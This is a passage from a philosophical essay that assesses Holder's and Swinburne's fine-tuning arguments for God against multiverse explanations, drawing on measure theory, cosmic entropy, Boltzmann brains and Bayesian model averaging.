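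John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Barnes reply that such scepticism proves too much. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell the Nicene Creed, a consistent sceptic would have to deny that this was evidence for God, since nobody can tell how likely God was to do it. Mawson (2011), in *Explaining the Fine Tuning of the Universe to Us*, uses a similar example against people who think we can't speak of probabilities here without observing many universes. He imagines scientists discovering that every particle of a fundamental type bears a tiny inscription saying that God created it.

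Donahue agrees that these examples refute total scepticism, but he points out that they don't show how likely God was to make life. To address that, he uses an argument by Michael Rota. If we can see a powerful reason for someone to do something, and no comparable reason for the alternatives, we should give some real probability to their doing it. The value of embodied persons is such a reason. Paul Draper has raised the worry that there is so much animal suffering that the total value of our universe might be negative. Donahue replies that we can't work out the total. But if we can't, it is also hard to be confident that God would have wanted a universe like this one.

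The same difficulty arises for theists who answer the problem of evil by saying that we have little insight into God's reasons. Boyce (2026), in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument*, argues that they can still use the argument.

Swinburne is more willing to give numbers. In 2005 he put the probability that God would make beings like us at 0.2 or 0.3, and in 2012 he put it at 0.5. He reasoned that making humans and not making them would be equally good choices, given both their special goodness and the evil they might do. In the worked example, a probability of 0.2 would put God ahead of many universes by two to one, and 0.5 would put God ahead by five to one. But Swinburne gets 0.5 by dividing God's options into two, and dividing them more finely, as Manson does, would give a smaller number.

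### If God made many universes

Since God could have made many universes, evidence of others wouldn't rule God out. Swinburne thinks God has some reason to create them, since variety is good and even a lifeless universe can be beautiful, like a work of art. He considers God with many universes at least as probable as God with one. He calculates that God's existence would become only slightly less probable if physicists established that there were many universes. The calculation depends on his view that a multiverse without God has a far lower prior probability than God does, so anyone unpersuaded by the argument from simplicity has no reason to accept the result.

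Rota has also replied directly to Holder's work on White's objection. He concludes that theists can reformulate the fine-tuning argument to avoid the objection based on many universes without God. Boyce and Swenson credit Rota and Thomas Metcalf with the related point that a multiverse that exists for a purpose would arguably contain a greater proportion of life-permitting universes than one that does not. This would make it more likely that our universe permits life. Even White could accept this, because such a purpose would separately improve each universe's chance of permitting life.

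## Whether many universes would lead us to expect ours

In the 2002 paper, Holder accepts that many universes would explain why there is life, but he prefers God as the explanation because he gives God a higher prior probability. Elsewhere he challenges the many-universes explanation itself. In a 2001 article, he argues that even infinitely many universes need not include every possible one. In a 2007 Faraday Paper, and at greater length in *A Universe Designed for Life?* (2026), he argues that most observers in a multiverse would see a universe much less orderly than ours.

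### Counting universes

People sometimes say that if there are infinitely many universes, every possible universe must exist somewhere. Holder disputed this in "The realization of infinitely many universes in cosmology", a 2001 article in *Religious Studies*, and gave a chapter of his 2004 book the same title.

The argument is about universes that are regions of one infinite space or stages in one endless sequence. It starts from the claim that there are only countably many of them, meaning we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. This is obvious for a sequence. If the universes are regions above some minimum size, a grid of points can be made fine enough for every region to contain at least one. We can number the points by working outwards from any starting place, and so number the regions.

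Possible universes, on the other hand, are uncountable. A constant could presumably take any value within some range, and Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list, even an infinite one, contains every number in a range. So some possible universes do not exist, even if infinitely many others do. Finally, Holder argues that existing universes make up a negligible part of the possible ones, a set of "measure zero".

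Measure is a generalisation of length. We can cover an infinite numbered list of points on a metre-long line by placing a strip half a millimetre wide over the first point, a strip half as wide over the second, and so on. The widths add up to only one millimetre, and we could make that total as small as we liked by starting with a narrower strip. The total length of the list is therefore zero, and a point picked at random from the line has zero probability of being on it.

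This refutes the claim that infinitely many universes guarantee every possibility, but explaining fine-tuning requires only that some universe permit life. Life needs constants within narrow ranges, and even a narrow range has a positive length. Suppose each universe gets its constants in an independent random trial, with a fixed chance p of permitting life. The chance that n universes all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If p is 10⁻²⁹, Collins's figure for gravity, about 7 × 10²⁸ universes give an even chance of life, and infinitely many give life with probability 1. Holder grants this, and his argument shows only that infinitely many universes are not enough without random variation of the right kind.

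The objection has even less force against the multiverse of string theory and inflation, because 10⁵⁰⁰ sets of constants is a finite number. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) explains that bubble universes would go on forming forever, leaving infinite time for even the most improbable constants to occur.

Holder later asks whether string theory allows enough possibilities for this multiverse. The cosmological constant, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate, is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than physicists calculate it should be. With only 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, probably none would have a value small enough for life. With 10⁵⁰⁰, some probably would, though Holder doubts anyone has shown the same for all the constants together. He would also find it surprising if there were enough possibilities.

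### Infinite ranges

Infinity also causes trouble for arguments for design. Suppose gravity could have had any strength from zero upwards, with equal ranges equally probable. The probabilities of all the one-unit ranges should add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if each is positive and to zero if each is zero. If we ignore this and give the life-permitting range a probability of zero because it is a finite part of an infinite whole, the same reasoning applies to any finite range, however wide. Gravity would then count as finely tuned even if life could survive a trillionfold change in it. Holder avoids the problem by following Collins, who considers strengths only up to 10³⁸ times the actual one. Holder then needs a reason for choosing that limit, since the probability depends on it.

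The physicist Sean Carroll shows how much such choices can matter in *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?* (2014). If we treat all densities of the early universe as equally probable, it looks like an extraordinary coincidence that Ω was so close to 1, the value at which space is flat. Carroll instead uses a measure derived from the equations of general relativity. This measure becomes infinite for flat universes, so he concludes that almost all universes are flat and there is no coincidence to explain. Gary Gibbons and Neil Turok found the same infinity and dealt with it by discarding the flat universes. If Carroll is right, Holder should drop Ω from his examples.

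### What a typical observer would see

In his second argument, Holder accepts that a multiverse would probably contain life, but asks whether we are typical of that life. He takes the requirement that we be typical from the cosmologist Dennis Sciama, and it is close to Bostrom's self-sampling assumption. Some features of our universe seem more precise than life requires. For example, protons last at least 10²² times the present age of the universe. The cosmological constant could apparently be ten times larger without threatening galaxies or stars. That discrepancy is small, and Janssen is willing to accept one as large as a factor of 100 in a theory that accounts for a factor of 10¹²⁰.

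The discrepancy in entropy is much larger. Entropy measures disorder, and Ludwig Boltzmann defined it as the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look alike on a large scale. Air spread through a room has more entropy than air squeezed into one corner, because there are more ways to spread it out. On the scale of the universe, gravity reverses this because it tends to pull matter into clumps. Black holes have the most entropy, so the smooth early universe was extremely orderly.

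According to Carroll, the entropy of the observable universe was about 10⁸⁸ at first and is about 10¹⁰³ now. It would be about 10¹²² if all the matter were in one black hole. Holder gives Roger Penrose's figure for the maximum, 10¹²³. Since entropy is the logarithm of the number of possible arrangements, this maximum means there are roughly 10^(10¹²³) of them. Only about 10^(10⁸⁸) are as orderly as the early universe was. Dividing one number by the other means subtracting the exponents, and 10⁸⁸ is negligible next to 10¹²³, so the chance of getting an arrangement like ours at random is about 1 in 10^(10¹²³).

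Life needs much less order than this. Penrose estimated the chance that random collisions of particles would produce the whole solar system, including its inhabitants, at better than 1 in 10^(10⁶⁰). So for every universe like ours, random selection would produce something like 10^(10¹²³) universes with a single solar system surrounded by chaos. Holder accepts that a big enough multiverse would probably include our universe. But nearly all the multiverse's inhabitants would see far less order than we do, and he concludes that our observations are hardly more probable given many universes than given one.

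Holder puts this into the odds form of Bayes's theorem, where G stands for God, M for many universes without God, and F for the fine-tuning we observe, including all its order. With his figure of 0.1 for P(F | G), and about 1 in 10^(10¹²³) for P(F | M), the ratio of the likelihoods is about 10^(10¹²³), so a moderate difference between the priors would not affect the result. To favour M, an atheist would have to give God a prior below 1 in 10^(10¹²³), which Holder thinks would be plausible only if the idea of God were incoherent.

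Holder's preference for God now rests almost entirely on the likelihoods, so it no longer matters much whether God is simpler than a multiverse. The probability that God would make a universe like ours also matters less, since Donahue's figure of 10⁻¹⁸ would support Holder's conclusion as well as 0.1 would. Holder still has to explain why God would make so much more than one solar system, and he answers that a larger cosmos has more value, both for creatures who can study it and for God's contemplation.

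The new argument also uses a different rule. In 2002 Holder reasoned from the fact that our universe exists. A multiverse containing every arrangement would make that certain, so P(F | M) would be 1 however untypical we were. In the new argument he gets the tiny figure by asking what a randomly chosen observer would see, as Bostrom does. Holder may have changed his mind, but he can't use the old rule to defend many universes and the new one to reject them.

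### Was the beginning random?

Penrose's figure applies only if universes begin in arrangements picked at random, all equally probable. Carroll agrees that the early universe looks very special by the usual measure, but his figure covers only histories in which the universe was as smooth as ours 380,000 years after the Big Bang. He estimates that about one in 10^(66,000,000) of these was also smooth near the very beginning. The fraction of all possible histories that were smooth at 380,000 years is undefined, because possible irregularities have no upper limit.

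Carroll nevertheless supports Holder on two points, saying that inflation can't explain the smoothness by itself and that life could exist with far fewer stars and galaxies. String theory's range of constants doesn't explain the smoothness either. As *The Arrow Of Time In The Landscape* (2007) points out, dividing Penrose's number by 10⁵⁰⁰ has practically no effect, since it subtracts only 500 from an exponent of 10¹²³. A multiverse explanation needs some physical reason for universes to begin smoothly.

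Several physicists and philosophers are looking for one. Turok and Boyle (2022), in *Gravitational entropy and the flatness, homogeneity and isotropy puzzles*, adapt Stephen Hawking's method for calculating black hole entropy. They find that, given special conditions at the Big Bang and enough total entropy, the most probable universe is flat and looks the same everywhere on large scales. They say much remains to be done, including adding black holes and particles with mass to the calculation.

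Gryb and Friederich (2025), in *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus*, start from the idea that nobody can observe the overall size of the universe, only its proportional rate of change, and so treat overall size as surplus to the physical description. This changes which states count as typical. In their model of many bodies attracting one another by Newton's law, early states are typically smooth. Boltzmann's way of counting states works well for systems like boxes of gas, but *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) treats extending it to the whole universe as a further assumption.

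Holder could answer with an objection that Luke Barnes makes in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* (2011). Barnes accuses the physicist Victor Stenger of solving the problem by assuming a smooth expansion, which is the thing that needs explaining. Moving the low-entropy state from the beginning of history to the middle doesn't help, because it is just as improbable there. This is a good objection to anyone who merely assumes smoothness, but Turok and Boyle, and Gryb and Friederich, try to derive smoothness.

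Holder's other answer comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who imagines dividing a square into a million small squares and colouring them according to the first million digits of π. If the result were a beautiful painting, we would be amazed, even though the digits could not have been different. Holder would be just as amazed by a law that made a universe like ours inevitable. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the figure of 1 in 10^(10¹²³), because if a law settles how universes begin, we can't work out the probability by counting arrangements of particles.

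### Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann suggested that the order around us is a chance fluctuation in a much larger universe that is otherwise completely disordered. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so we should expect no more order than our existence requires. Holder's argument against the multiverse is essentially the same. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to Boltzmann brains, which are isolated minds that form by chance, with false memories, and soon fall apart.

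In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), Carroll estimates how many Boltzmann brains a universe would contain. A universe that lasted only as long as ours has so far would almost certainly contain none. One that lasted e^(10¹²²) seconds, with the same rate of fluctuations throughout, would contain about e^(10¹²²) of them and at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. The standard model of our universe may predict such an endless future, even if no others exist. If so, most observers would be Boltzmann brains even if God had made only this universe, and Holder's rule would make P(F | G) tiny too. Holder would have to add that God prevents the brains from forming or ends the universe in time.

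Carroll doubts the rule itself. He borrows an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, in which there is an even chance that Jupiter has a trillion intelligent inhabitants. If we reason as random observers in the solar system, the fact that we are human reduces that chance to less than one per cent, even though we haven't observed Jupiter. Carroll prefers to compare ourselves only with observers who have exactly our evidence, so people who see one solar system and chaos beyond it do not count against a multiverse. His rule doesn't exclude all Boltzmann brains, however, since some would have all our memories and apparent observations.

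Carroll objects that models dominated by Boltzmann brains "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". If we were fluctuations, everything we think we know about physics would be a fluctuation too, including our reasons for accepting the model. He therefore gives such models a prior of zero or nearly zero, and says cosmologists should modify or replace them. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how this reasoning could rule out models that otherwise fit the observations. But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) rejects the reasoning, arguing that with suitable priors even observers who know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will take themselves to be ordinary.

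A model can avoid the problem in several ways. Our kind of space might decay before many brains form, or it might settle into a quantum state in which nothing fluctuates, though Carroll admits that the second idea is controversial. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) describes a universe that keeps returning to low entropy, and works out a condition that the length of the cycle must meet for ordinary observers to be in the majority.

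Eternal inflation is a harder case because it can produce infinitely many Boltzmann brains and infinitely many ordinary observers, and physicists have no agreed way to compare the two. Janssen calls this measure problem unsolved. The problem makes it hard to derive predictions from a multiverse, including Holder's figure for P(F | M).

### Allowing for other models

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) thinks Bayes's theorem can deal with these models without Carroll's principle. In his simplified example, ordinary observers have only orderly experiences, while Boltzmann brains have every possible experience equally often. Suppose there are a million kinds of disorderly experience for each orderly kind, and the brains vastly outnumber everyone else. An orderly experience like ours is then about a million times more probable on a model without the brains. Even if that model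 were initially a thousand times less probable than its rival, our orderly experience would make it about a thousand times more probable.

The same reasoning changes Holder's result. "Many universes" covers a whole family of models, and its likelihood is the average of theirs, weighted by their shares of the prior. Suppose 999 parts in a thousand go to models on which Penrose's figure is right, and one part goes to models that make a universe as orderly as ours practically certain. Then

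P(F | M) = 0.999 × 10^(−10¹²³) + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001

If P(F | G) is 0.1, the likelihoods now favour God by 100 to 1 instead of 10^(10¹²³) to 1. The priors matter again, and so does the figure of 0.1, because with Donahue's 10⁻¹⁸ the likelihoods would favour many universes by 10¹⁵ to 1. To keep his original result, Holder would have to put the chance that any of the more favourable models is true at no more than about 1 in 10^(10¹²³), and nobody is entitled to be that certain about cosmology. A law that explained the order would also help the single-universe hypothesis, but the constants of a single universe would still have to be right by luck.

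Holder could reply that one part in a thousand is too high, because a law that makes our order likely would have to be very special. But Penrose himself has proposed such a law, the Weyl curvature hypothesis, which restricts the geometry of space and time at the Big Bang so that the universe begins smoothly. Carroll warns that a state can be simple to describe without being natural. Holder and Swinburne, however, judge priors by simplicity, and by that standard a short law requiring a smooth beginning can't have a prior anywhere near as low as 1 in 10^(10¹²³). If such models had a share of only 10⁻¹⁸, the likelihoods would favour God by 10¹⁷ to 1, provided God had a one-in-ten chance of making a universe like ours.
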